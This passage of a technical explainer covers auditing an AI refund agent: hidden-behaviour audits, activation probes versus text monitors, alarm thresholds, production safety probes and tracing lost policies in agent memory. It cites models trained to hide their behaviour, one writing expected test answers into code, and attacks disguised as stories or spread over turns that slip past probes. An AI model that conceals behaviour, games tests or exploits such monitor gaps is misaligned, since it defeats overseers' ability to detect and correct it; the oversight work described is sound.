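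This is a large relative gain, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. Earlier work also helped Fraser-Taliente and colleagues choose the layer, because it had found signs of the motive near the middle of the model. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the motive. When the auditor could search the text used in the first stage of training, it did well by searching, and the descriptions did not improve its results further.

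Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a broader comparison with 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours and had learned not to admit it. An investigator agent could always talk to the model, and the researchers gave it one additional tool at a time. It then made up to ten guesses about the behaviour. They conclude that tools using internals help mainly on easier targets. In the revised version of their paper, Sheshadri and colleagues report these success rates:

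| Tools | Success rate over all models |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| A helper model starts the target's answers for it | 51.6% |
| A helper model gets the target to write user messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model gets the target to continue plain text | 58.0% |

None of these tools uses activations, though some closed APIs may not allow all of them. Tools that used internals raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confession. On models that had learned from example conversations, with the same weaker training, success stayed at about 34%. On models with stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

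In one group of 16 runs, the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, found a model's bias against AI regulation once through conversation alone. It found the bias 8 times with sparse autoencoder features and 14 times with activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. But it found the bias 15 times when a helper model wrote the start of the target's answers. In another case, the features pointed to programming-contest problems, but the investigator didn't discover that the model was writing the expected test answers directly into its code. A stronger investigator might make better use of such clues. These tests also concern a model's general habits, so they can't measure how much internals would add to the investigation of a single refund.

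### A test an auditor can apply

A shop that is considering a probe can find out on its own refund conversations whether it adds anything:

1. Fix the moment. Both monitors get everything up to the point just before the refund call, and nothing after it.
2. Use the same text. The baseline gets the whole context that produced the activations, including tool results. If the auditor lacks part of it, such as hidden reasoning, she records what is missing, because a gain for the probe may come from that part.
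3. Train the baseline. It learns from the same labelled conversations as the probe. She should try TF-IDF and a capable language model, and keep whichever does better on data outside the final test.
4. Separate exposure from commitment. She picks out the conversations in which something pushed the agent towards an unapproved payment, such as a false claim of approval. Within that group, she trains and tests the monitors on whether the agent paid.
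5. Group the folds. All conversations from the same customer, or built from the same test script, stay together.
6. Test text alone, activations alone and both together, and calculate an interval for the difference by resampling whole groups.

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) shows why the first two steps matter. It reports an AUROC of 0.998 for a probe that detects, before the model writes anything, attempts to steal passwords and keys. The four text baselines scored between 0.73 and 0.90, but they used the model's output. The comparison therefore changed both the kind of evidence and when it was collected, and a classifier trained on the prompts might have done as well as the probe. The researchers describe their results as preliminary.

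The result of the last step can guide the shop's decision:

| Result | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|
| Text alone does as well as both together, with a narrow interval | The probe adds no useful accuracy, though it may be cheaper to run |
| Both together do clearly better | The activations help her predict payments beyond what her text baseline can do |
| The interval is wide | She needs more distinct customers or scripts, because repeats of the same ones add little |
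| The probe recognises pressure but can't predict payment | It can pick out conversations for review, but it isn't evidence that the agent was about to break the rule |

A company that uses a closed model can already run the text-baseline half of this test. If the baseline separates nearly all unapproved payments from proper ones on grouped folds, activations could add little, and the company needn't negotiate for access to them for this purpose.

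## Setting an alarm threshold for a readout

A probe that beats its text baseline ranks the shop's refund conversations better, but an alarm also needs a threshold. A good AUROC doesn't guarantee that a usable threshold exists. AUROC weights every pair of a good and a bad case equally, while the threshold for an alarm with few false positives depends mostly on the good cases with the highest scores.

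Bad cases are usually rare. Suppose a shop's agent handles 10,000 refund conversations a day and 20 of them end in an unapproved payment. A monitor with a 64% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would catch about 13 of the 20 and raise 499 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 40 would be real. The shop should therefore first set the highest false-alarm rate it can handle, its false-alarm budget, and then compare monitors by the share of bad cases they catch within that budget.

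The two measures can move in opposite directions. Gao retrained the monitor that predicts refusals to concentrate on false-alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a 10% false-alarm budget it detected 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. Gao had already seen the test results before retraining, and a similar attempt at a 5% budget made detection much worse, so the result doesn't show that this kind of retraining reliably improves monitors. It does show that the monitor with the highest AUROC may not be the best one at a given false-alarm budget.

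### Steps, runs and tasks

A 5% false-alarm rate can mean 5% of steps or 5% of conversations. Suppose a monitor scores every step of a run and wrongly flags a harmless step with probability p. If the n steps are independent, the chance that it flags none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, so

P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Harmless steps in the run | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm, with p = 5% | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

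To keep false alarms to 5% of ten-step conversations, the shop would need a rate of about 0.5% per step.

Steps in the same conversation are rarely independent, so the shop can't work out the rate of false alarms per conversation from the rate per step. The rate per conversation can be anywhere from about 5%, if a customer's odd wording raises the score at every step and the false alarms fall in the same few conversations, to 50%, if no two false alarms fall in the same conversation. It is better to take the highest score from each good conversation and set the threshold on those scores.

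The right unit for counting false alarms depends on what each alarm pauses or sends to a reviewer. If the runtime pauses single tool calls, the unit is the step. If a reviewer opens each flagged conversation once, the unit is the run. If the agent can retry a failed refund in a new session and the reviewer handles all the attempts together, the unit may be the whole task. The tester has to choose the unit before the test, or she could pick whichever one gives the best numbers.

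The choice of unit can matter a lot. In the AgentDojo test, Gao counted each task, with its ten attempts, as one unit, as in a system that retries. At a 5% budget, the text monitor detected 2 of 38 bad cases. When Gao reanalysed the data with only the first attempt at each task and a new threshold, the monitor detected 5 of 14. Both figures are correct, but a company whose agent gets one attempt can't use the first, and 14 cases are too few to rely on the second.

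### How many good cases a threshold needs

In the example with fourteen refunds, flagging every score above 0.92 produced no false alarms among ten good cases. This is only weak evidence that the false-alarm rate is low, because a threshold with a true rate of 20% would still produce none in ten good cases about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

The same reasoning gives the minimum number of cases. The auditor collects m good cases that she didn't use for training, and sets the threshold at their highest score. Let α be her false-alarm budget and δ the risk she accepts of exceeding it. The threshold is too low if more than a share α of future good cases would score above it. For that to happen, all m calibration cases must have come from the lower-scoring 1 − α of good cases, which has a probability of at most (1 − α)ᵐ. She therefore needs

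(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ, or m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For a 5% budget and 95% confidence, log 0.05 / log 0.95 is 58.4, so she needs 59 cases.

| False-alarm budget | Good cases needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If there are too few cases, no threshold meets the requirement, and the auditor should raise no alarms. Additional cases let the auditor choose a lower threshold and detect more. For a 5% budget, Gao used the second-highest of 100 scores as the threshold in one setting and the twelfth-highest of 372 in another.

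Statisticians developed this kind of rule long before anyone used it to monitor language models. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015) set thresholds at a ranked score with a guarantee on false alarms, and *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) gives the same minimum for classifiers that may decline to decide. Meeting this minimum doesn't guarantee that the alarm will detect anything.

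The cases also have to be independent, and repeated runs of one task are not. Suppose a tester writes six refund scripts and runs each ten times. If a phrase in one script sets off a false alarm, it will probably do so in all ten runs. Her 60 runs therefore count as only six independent cases, which can support a false-alarm budget no lower than about 39%. For the same reason, ten conversations with one persistent customer should count as one case.

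### Detection at fixed budgets

Gao applied this rule to the four settings from the earlier comparison of text and activations. The percentages below come from test cases that were not used for calibration, except for 52 of the 969 requests in the refusal test.

| What the monitor predicts | Evidence | AUROC | 5% budget: false alarms / detected | 10% budget: false alarms / detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
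| High-stakes input | Text | 0.940 | 0.3% / 37.8% | 5.0% / 66.6% |
| | Both | 0.957 | 0.7% / 64.2% | 2.3% / 74.2% |
| Refusal | Text | 0.899 | 4.7% / 61.3% | 11.8% / 74.1% |
| | Both | 0.935 | 2.4% / 71.9% | 9.1% / 78.2% |
| AgentDojo attack carried out | Text | 0.786 | 2.7% / 5.3% | 20.0% / 57.9% |
| | Both | 0.799 | 0% / 2.6% | 20.0% / 57.9% |
| | Activations, averaged over the request | 0.922 (per attempt) | 0% / 0% | 0% / 10.5% |
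| Web agent's failure | Text | 0.850 | No threshold | No threshold |
| | Both | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

Activations helped most in the first two settings. On high-stakes inputs, adding them raised detection at the 5% budget from 37.8% to 64.2%. AUROC rose by less than 0.02, so an auditor who looked only at AUROC would have missed most of the benefit. The size of the gain is uncertain because only 69 good cases were available for calibration. Each monitor's threshold was its highest score on those cases, so one unusual case could have shifted it. At the 10% budget, where the threshold was the third-highest score, the gain shrank to 7.6 points and its interval included zero.

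The gain for refusals, from 61.3% to 71.9%, is better supported because that threshold came from 372 cases. The gain was still 8.3 points on requests that weren't in the training data. But no monitor reached the 80% detection rate that Gao required at both budgets.

The AgentDojo monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 detected none of the 38 bad cases at the 5% budget. Part of the discrepancy arises because the AUROC measures how well the monitor ranked single attempts, while the threshold had to stay above the highest-scoring safe attempt in nearly every task. An operator whose system retries tasks would face the same problem. The test also had fewer bad cases than the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance, so it can't show that activations never work for such attacks.

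For the web agent, Gao had only 23 independent good cases for calibration, too few even for a 10% false-alarm budget. The system therefore abstained and raised no alarms, which could easily be misreported as a false-alarm rate of zero.

### When the model or the work changes

A calibrated threshold holds only while new cases resemble the calibration cases. In AgentDojo, the monitor that used only last-token activations had a 10% false-alarm budget but flagged 14 of 75 good cases (18.7%). A rate that high would have had about a 0.2% chance if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution. The model and threshold were the same, but the users' tasks differed. False alarms were also unevenly spread. At the 5% budget, the text monitor wrongly flagged 2.7% of good cases overall but 14.3% of those in the simulated Slack workspace. If the shop lets its agent handle warranty claims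 as well as refunds, it should recalibrate the threshold and check the false-alarm rate for each kind of request.

Probes can also become less accurate in longer conversations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 13.7% of attacks in short prompts but 99.1% in very long ones, where the harmful request was a tiny part of the text. Probes that used the highest-scoring tokens instead missed almost none of the long attacks. But any harmless token could then set off the alarm, and one such probe flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

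Updating the model can also make a probe less accurate, because the probe's weights only fit the activations it learned from. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models, updated the models in twelve ways and reused the old probes. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests. Fine-tuning with small added sets of weights lowered it that much in 43% of tests, or 54% when the model was also quantised.

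The AUROC again understated the damage. Across all updates, the median AUROC of the probe for high-stakes inputs fell by only 0.014, but its median detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate fell by 11.7 percentage points. The information was usually still in the activations, in a slightly different direction. In a follow-up test, Duan repaired all 111 damaged probes by realigning the activations, without new labels. The shop would still need labelled cases to check that a repair worked. If it buys probe scores from a provider, it should repeat its calibration whenever the model identifier in its log changes.

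### Probes in production

Google and Anthropic both reported in January 2026 on probes for their commercial models. These probes screen for dangerous requests rather than violations of company policy, but the companies had to solve the same threshold problem.

Kramár and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. They chose each threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates on validation data. A false alarm on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless question about security 2. With this weighting, the probe they selected had these error rates in tests:

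| Kind of prompt | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary short coding requests | 0.7% falsely flagged |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking security questions | 6.7% falsely flagged |
| Harmless long prompts | 1.2% falsely flagged |
| Short attacks | 8.6% missed |
| Attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% missed |
| Attacks that another model had disguised as stories | 42.5% missed |

The last two rows matter for any company whose customers might try to persuade an agent to misbehave. Even a false alarm rate of 0.7% would mean 7,000 false alarms per million ordinary requests, too many to block outright. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tested a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. Passing on about 8% of cases gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars overlapped.

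Anthropic's system also has two stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that monitors Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations during every exchange to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a separate language model scores the text, and the system combines the two scores. During a month of shadow deployment on live traffic, from 1 December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, whereas an earlier version had refused 0.38%. False alarms made up at most 0.05% of queries, since that figure also includes any queries that deserved refusal.

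The risk of a false alarm could also grow over a single reply, because the probe scores every token and one flag blocks the rest of the answer. The researchers averaged the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens during training, and used a running average afterwards, so that one odd token wouldn't set off the alarm.

Missed attacks are harder to count in live traffic because nobody notices them. Cunningham and colleagues instead had people attack the system for about 1,700 hours. In roughly 198,000 attempts, the attackers found one serious weakness and no method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. That is good evidence for this system, but it took far more calibration data and testing than a shop could manage for its refund agent.

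### What to do with a flag

A flag from a probe can lead to a later review, a request for approval, or a block. A runtime check can already stop a $340 refund with no approval on record, so a probe would be more useful for unclear cases, such as two $170 refunds on one order. Reviewing such a case later wouldn't delay an honest customer's refund, but the money would already be gone. A block could deny a customer money the shop owes her. Asking a manager to approve the payment first is probably the best compromise, since a false alarm would then only delay the refund.

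But people who see mostly harmless requests may stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its programming agent approve 93% of permission prompts. The company built a classifier to replace many of these prompts. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not activations. In a test on real internal traffic, a quick first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second stage reduced this to 0.4%. The second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could be from about 10% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a considerably higher miss rate, partly because the classifier doesn't check some file edits.

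With a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 100 checked actions would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm if the alarms were independent. Anthropic's runtime therefore blocks a flagged action and tells the agent to find a safer way, rather than ending the session at the first flag. A person takes over after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in total. If nobody is available, the runtime stops the agent.

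Interrupting an agent can also make it fail. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict from the text whether an agent would fail its task, with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a set of research questions, these interventions lowered the success rate of one model, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to between 35% and 39%. The success rates of two other models fell by zero to seven percentage points. The interventions helped only on household tasks that the agents nearly always failed without them, and the improvement there was small.

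Their formula for the change in success rate is

Δ = p · r − (1 − p) · d

where p is the share of runs that would fail without intervention, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of good runs that it spoils. Suppose 4% of the shop's refund conversations would go wrong, a warning would rescue 70% of them, and it would spoil 5% of the rest. Then Δ = 0.028 − 0.048 = −0.02, so the warning would do more harm than good if both kinds of error cost the same. An unapproved payment may well cost more than a delayed refund, and the shop should weight the two terms accordingly.

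Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating these rates in a pilot with 50 tasks. That works when failures are common. At the shop, 50 ordinary conversations would contain about two failures, too few to estimate how often a warning helps. The pilot would therefore also need staged requests that push the agent towards an unapproved payment.

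## Finding out whether memory delivered the policy to the model

An alarm can stop an unapproved refund, but the shop still has to find out what to repair. If the refund rule never reached the model's context, the model couldn't have applied it, and switching to a better model may not help. The auditor therefore has to trace the rule from the person who stated it to the text the model received just before it paid the refund.

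### Five steps from the manager to the model

| Step | Record that proves it happened | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody gives the rule to the system | The message or document that contains it | A manager announces the rule in a meeting, and nobody enters it |
| Memory writes it down | The store just after that session | The entry mentions approval but not the $200 limit |
| Memory keeps it | The store at the time of the refund, and its change log | A later update deletes or overwrites the entry |
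| Retrieval selects it | The search query and the entries it returned | The search returns notes on late deliveries instead |
| The runtime places it in the context | The exact text sent to the model | Compaction removes it |

Starting with the last row is quickest. If the context before the refund call contains the whole rule, memory delivered it, and the auditor can turn to the model and the runtime. If it doesn't, she works upwards to a step where the rule was still intact, and the step after that is the first that failed.

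The incorrect entry may not be the only fault. The search might have missed even a correct entry, so repairing what memory writes wouldn't necessarily get the rule to the model. She has to test the repair by running the request again.

### Rules that never enter the store intact

An auditor can easily conclude that an agent's memory lost a rule when the agent was never given it. *MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that checks for this mistake. An agent helps 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden characteristics, such as a preference for blunt feedback. The researchers then try to reconstruct these characteristics from the agent's memory. When a reconstruction fails, a language model checks whether the task could have brought up the characteristic and whether the transcript contains enough evidence of it. The benchmark counts the failure against memory only if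 both are true.

Ma and colleagues also read each store both in full and through the system's own search, which returned five entries. If the information is in the store but not among the five, the fault is in retrieval. The reconstructions scored about 0.6 out of 1, and lower when they relied on the search. Yet the agents completed nearly all their tasks, even with no memory. A refund agent's good record on ordinary requests is therefore weak evidence that its memory contains the approval rule.

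Memory can also store a rule without the part that matters. Garg, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MemFail*, check for four types of failure in a fixed order:

1. **Storage error:** the store contains no trace of the information.
2. **Summary error:** a trace is there, but a critical detail is missing.
3. **Retrieval error:** the entry is faithful, but the search doesn't return it.
4. **Reasoning error:** the model receives the entry and still answers wrongly.

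One of their summary errors closely resembles the refund rule. A text describes a character named Thorne, who starts building clockwork automatons "only when his motivation is 8 out of 10 or higher". The entries retrieved from memory mentioned the automatons and a chart of his motivation, but not the threshold of 8. The researchers asked the model whether he would start one at a motivation of 5. The correct answer was no, but the model answered that he might tinker, though he probably wouldn't begin a full build.

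The same kind of compression could turn "refunds above $200 need a manager's approval" into "some refunds need approval". A keyword search for "approval" would still match that entry, so the auditor has to compare it with the original wording.

Garg and colleagues tested four memory systems and found few storage errors except in Mem0, which tended to leave details out of long texts. They also tested a simple system that saved every conversation word for word, so it couldn't make summary errors. It did best on rules with conditions and worst when the answer depended on several scattered entries. A refund limit fits in one sentence, so the shop has little reason to let a model rephrase it.

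### Rules that disappear later

An agent's memory can be correct in the first week and lose a rule over the following months. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*. They questioned ten memory systems at ten points in simulated histories of 50 sessions and about 122,000 tokens.

One system, Summarize, has a model rewrite its old summary and the latest session into a new summary each time. The summary may contain at most 2% as many words as the history it covers. In one run with GPT-6 Luna, the user mentioned once, in session 4, that she was loyal to a certain skincare brand:

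| Session | Length of the summary | Position of the brand | Agent's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 340 words | Word 136 | Correct |
| 30 | 1,255 words | Word 1,164 | Correct |
| 35 | 1,470 words | Gone | "Not specified" |
| 45 | 1,776 words | Gone | A different brand |

Between sessions 30 and 35, every new summary was too long, even after a second attempt, so the software cut 159 to 630 words off the end. The mention of the brand had moved towards the end, and one of these cuts probably removed it. The summarising model was instructed to preserve everything about the user's preferred brands word for word, but the software cut the text regardless of its content.

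A refund rule could disappear in the same way. The auditor can find out when it disappeared if the shop saves every version of the summary. The shop can prevent the loss by keeping the rule in a separate file that the runtime adds to every request, as Anthropic advises.

A model that manages its own notes can destroy them faster. In another run, GPT-4o mini kept a notebook about the same user. It first recorded the skincare brand as a "preferred store". From session 12, the only note about cosmetics concerned a neighbour's favourite brand. The agent named that brand as the user's, although the correct name was still in the notebook. After session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five.

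Across all the histories, each design had its own weakness. These are the results at session 50 with GPT-6 Luna:

| Memory system | How it works | Facts missing from memory | Changed facts answered with a wrong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | Keeps every message and searches them | 0% | 54% |
| Mem0 | Extracts separate facts and searches them | 8% | 35% |
| Self-managed | The model edits a notebook | 9% | 6% |
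| Summarize | Rewrites one summary | 56% | 13% |
| Consolidating | Keeps the latest session and summarises the rest | 97% | 4% |

Consolidating tracked changes well but lost almost every fact that users had stated once and never repeated, and a standing rule is that kind of fact. Both summarising systems had the same tight word limit, and a higher limit would probably preserve more.

Naive RAG lost nothing but often returned an outdated version. If the shop had lowered its limit from $500 to $200, both numbers would still be in the memory store. The 54% probably overstates this danger, because each changed fact in the test had 24 versions and few shops change their refund limit that many times. In a longer test, Naive RAG gave the current version 97% of the time when there were six versions and 53% when there were twenty.

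Upgrading the model that maintains the memory can also erase rules. Zhu and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 take over a Consolidating memory that Claude Haiku 4.5 had built. By session 50, the share of early facts still in memory was 64 percentage points lower than in runs without the change. Memories that the model doesn't rewrite were almost unaffected. A team whose model rewrites its memory should therefore search that memory for every rule before and after an upgrade.

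### Replacing one stage at a time with a perfect version

Store copies and search logs show where a rule went missing. They don't show whether the agent would have behaved correctly if it had been there. To find out, an auditor can use an oracle replacement, which swaps one component for a perfect version of itself and repeats the test. Zhu and colleagues arrange these replacements as a ladder, with the same questions at every rung:

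| Rung | What the model receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Own memory | Whatever the system's own search returns | A₁ |
| Perfect retrieval | Every relevant entry in the system's own store | A₂ |
| Perfect context | Every relevant passage from the original history | A₃ |

Each subtraction assigns part of the error to one stage:

- retrieval error = A₂ − A₁
- write error = A₃ − A₂
- use error = 1 − A₃

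The three parts add up to 1 − A₁, the total error. Suppose the shop stages 100 large refunds and its agent asks for approval in 60 of them. With perfect retrieval it asks in 75, and with perfect context in 95. Retrieval then accounts for 15 of the 40 failures, the model's use of the rule for 5, and writing to memory for 20, so the shop should start with what gets written to memory.

The "perfect" versions also deliver competing information. In the refund test, they would supply both the old $500 limit and the current $200 limit without marking which is right, and if the model confuses them, that counts as a use error. Some systems have no search step because they place their whole memory in the context. For these, the researchers check whether the answer is in the memory text. They count a write error if it is missing and a read error if it is there but the model overlooked it.

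The write error includes anything the system stored correctly and lost later, so the auditor needs copies of the store from different dates to tell these losses from failures to store the information correctly. The subtractions can also mislead when stages interact. For example, extra entries from a perfect search may distract the model and lower its accuracy. Zhu and colleagues treat the result as a guide to which stage needs repair, not as an exact breakdown of causes. An auditor can run the whole ladder on a closed model because it only requires control over the input text.

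### What the ladder found

One question shows why the ladder is useful. A user's budgeting app works with ZephyrBank, and her acquaintance Alex's app works with StarlingBank. After 50 sessions, the researchers asked seven memory systems which bank the user's app works with, and six answered StarlingBank.

All six systems gave the same wrong answer, and perfect retrieval corrected three of them. Naive RAG's search, for instance, had returned both banks but not the messages that showed which app belonged to whom. So the model may not have had enough to answer, even if the log lists the right entry among the search results. The other three systems needed the original passages, so the fix for them is better writing to memory. Mem0, for example, had stored "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" as a separate fact, without recording what "it" was.

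When the model received only the relevant passages, it made almost no mistakes. The researchers then mixed the same passages into the text that each system had actually supplied:

| Memory system | Use error, relevant passages only | Use error, passages in the real context |
|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | 2% | 2% |
| Self-managed | 3% | 8% |
| LightMem | 2% | 12% |
| Summarize | 3% | 13% |
| Consolidating | 3% | 14% |
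| Mem0 | 2% | 20% |

The ladder's third rung can therefore make the model look more reliable than it is in practice. But the difference can't fairly be attributed to the model alone, because the memory system supplied the surrounding text.

A stronger model helps most in memory systems that rely on it most. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-6 Luna raised accuracy on unchanging facts after 50 sessions from 19% to 87% for the self-managed notebook, but only from 58% to 62% for Naive RAG, whose search depends less on the model's ability. Garg and colleagues saw little benefit from stronger models and sometimes found that they did worse. However, they changed only the model inside the memory system, while the figures above come from also changing the model that answered the questions. They also didn't test a free-form notebook. For the shop, a better model is a sensible repair if the model writes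 the memory itself, but a poor one if the search keeps missing the rule.

The questions in these tests name the information needed, which makes the search easier. A customer who wants a $340 refund, by contrast, doesn't mention approval rules. Zhu and colleagues also hid the questions in tasks, for example by asking for an email to "my current nutritionist" instead of the nutritionist's name. Accuracy fell across the systems and scenarios they tested. Most of the failed replies still looked complete, and only a minority asked the user for the missing information.

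### Knowing a rule without applying it

Memory may fail to deliver a rule during a task even if the agent can state the rule when asked. So if an auditor asks which refunds need approval and the agent answers "those above $200", she can't conclude that memory worked and the model ignored the rule. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) show why in *Know It, Act on It*. They tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences of simulated users, testing each preference twice in separate sessions. The "Know" test asks about the preference directly, for example whether the user has any seasonal allergies. The "Act" test sets a task where the preference should matter, such as planning a spring picnic, without mentioning it.

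They define the utilisation rate as

utilisation = (passed both tests) / (passed the Know test)

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in context, acted on about two thirds of the preferences it could recall. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, acted on 16.3% with the whole history in context and 54.6% with Mem0. The rates were lowest for preferences about health and therapy.

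In the Act test, a language model compared the agent's answer with one that the agent's model gave without any memory. The agent passed only if its answer took better account of the preference. A suitable answer could therefore fail if the answer without memory happened to be equally suitable, so the true gap between knowing and acting may be somewhat smaller than measured.

Feng and colleagues then examined all 722 cases in which Mem0 with GPT-4o mini passed the Know test but failed the Act test. In the first of two oracle replacements, they put the original piece of conversation into the context. If the agent now passed, they counted a retrieval failure. If it still failed, they added the bare preference, such as "This user has a pollen allergy". If it then passed, they counted a comprehension failure, because the model had been unable to extract the preference from the conversation. If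 it failed again, they counted an application failure.

| How the user had expressed the preference | Cases | Retrieval | Comprehension | Application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 273 | 48.7% | 34.8% | 16.5% |
| In passing, during another task | 168 | 11.3% | 69.6% | 19.0% |
| Only through behaviour | 281 | 24.9% | 60.9% | 14.2% |
| All | 722 | 30.7% | 53.0% | 16.2% |

Comprehension was the most common problem overall, mainly because many preferences were only hints. A written policy is closer to the first row, where nearly half the failures came from retrieval. In all these cases, the memory had provided enough to pass the Know test. The search found the preference when the question named it but missed it when the task only implied it. An agent could likewise find the approval rule for "Which refunds need approval?" but miss it for "I want my money back for order 5512", so the auditor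 should test the search with the customer's actual words.

The comprehension failures were the 95 of 273 direct cases in which the model missed the preference in the original conversation and used it only when it appeared alone. A model might similarly miss a refund limit in the middle of a long handbook, so the shop should probably also store the limit as a short separate entry.

In 45 of the 273 cases, the model was given the bare preference and still didn't act on it. These cases are the closest equivalent to a model that has the refund rule and ignores it. The share could be quite different for a current model, and the researchers didn't break down the failures of the newer models they tested. Applying a $200 limit is also easier than working out what a pollen allergy means for a picnic.

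### Tracing memory operations inside the model

The methods so far examine or replace the text that moves between memory and model. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, look for the failed stage in the model's internal computation. They mainly study Mem0, which uses a language model for three operations:

- **Write:** extract facts from a conversation.
- **Manage:** compare each new fact with similar stored facts, and choose to add, update, delete or do nothing.
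- **Read:** answer a question from the retrieved facts.

A mistake in Manage can be hard to notice because the output is always one of four valid commands. In one example, the smallest model in the study, Qwen3-0.6B, chose "update" and replaced a fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking. The 8-billion-parameter version left the fact about the car unchanged.

To find out which parts of the model perform each operation, the researchers trace circuits, which are groups of connected features that contribute to an output:

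1. They collect 200 cases in which the operation succeeded.
2. They replace part of each layer, called the MLP, with a transcoder. A transcoder has an encoder and a decoder like those of a sparse autoencoder, but instead of reproducing its input it predicts what the MLP would output.
3. They compute how strongly each feature affects later features and the model's next token. During this step they hold attention fixed, the mechanism that moves information between tokens.
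4. They keep the features that recur in many cases.
5. On cases they had set aside, they set the ten most frequent features to zero and measure the change in the probability of the model's preferred token, Δp. They compare this with the effect of random active features from the same layers.

The result of the last step is the causal gap:

gap = |Δp(circuit) − Δp(random)|

| Qwen3 model | Write | Manage | Read |
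|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| 4B | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| 8B | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| 14B | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |

In the smallest model, only Manage had a detectable circuit. The model appears to be able to choose among the four commands but not yet to handle the facts reliably, which fits the mistake with the car. Two Gemma 3 models showed the same pattern. A company that uses a small, cheap model to maintain its memory should therefore check that model's updates especially carefully.

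Setting features to zero changes what the model does, unlike removing inputs from a probe. Zeroing a larger set of Write and Read features in the 8B model cut the share of facts it recalled from 90% to 24%, while zeroing random features had almost no effect. In the 14B model, however, recall rose slightly, from 92% to 97%. The researchers think larger models spread the work over more features, so a fixed selection captures less of it.

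### How the diagnosis works and how accurate it is

To diagnose a wrong answer, Mao and colleagues rebuild the prompt for the final Read operation, with the entries that the agent retrieved at the time. They choose 30 typical features for each of the three operations. Let p be the probability of the answer token and p_o its probability after they set the features for operation o to zero. They compute

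d_o = p − p_o

and blame the operation with the largest drop. This takes one normal pass through the model and three altered ones. It requires no labelled failures.

They tested the method on 193 questions that the 8B model got wrong. The correct label was Write if the fact had never entered the store, Manage if a later decision had corrupted or overwritten it, and Read if it was in the store.

| Method | Trained on labelled failures | Correct stage |
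|---|---|---|
| Circuit diagnosis | No | 76.2% |
| A DeepSeek model reading the trace | No | 73.1% |
| Probe on the model's activations | Yes | 67.4% |
| Classifier on pipeline data | Yes | 63.4% |

Always answering "Read" would have been right in 79 of the 193 cases, or 40.9%, though the paper gives 51.0% for the most common class. The circuit diagnosis is clearly better than either figure. Its lead of 3.1 percentage points over the trace reader is much less certain, because it amounts to only six cases (147 correct against 141). That difference would be statistically convincing only if the two methods had made almost exactly the same mistakes. The labels are also uncertain, because they came partly from a language model that agreed with human annotators 84% of the time. A better trace reader or a better prompt might close the gap.

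The diagnosis was less accurate with the other models, at 57.1% for the 4B and 70.4% for the 14B. On two other benchmarks, its accuracy with the 8B model was 68.3% and 72.5% without any adjustment. Mao and colleagues report no results for the trace reader in these settings, so its small disadvantage could be larger or disappear there.

For those six cases, the auditor needs the model's weights, a transcoder for every layer, the memory store, and the exact entries the agent retrieved. The researchers used public transcoders, and tracing the circuits took about 13 GPU-hours per operation for each model. The trace reader needs just the text, so it is the only method a customer of a closed model could use.

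The three categories also leave out search failures, which are common. Mem0's search doesn't use the language model, so no circuit corresponds to it. If the search misses the right entry in the store, the correct label is still "Read". A shop that received this label wouldn't know whether to fix the search or the model unless it checked the list of retrieved entries.

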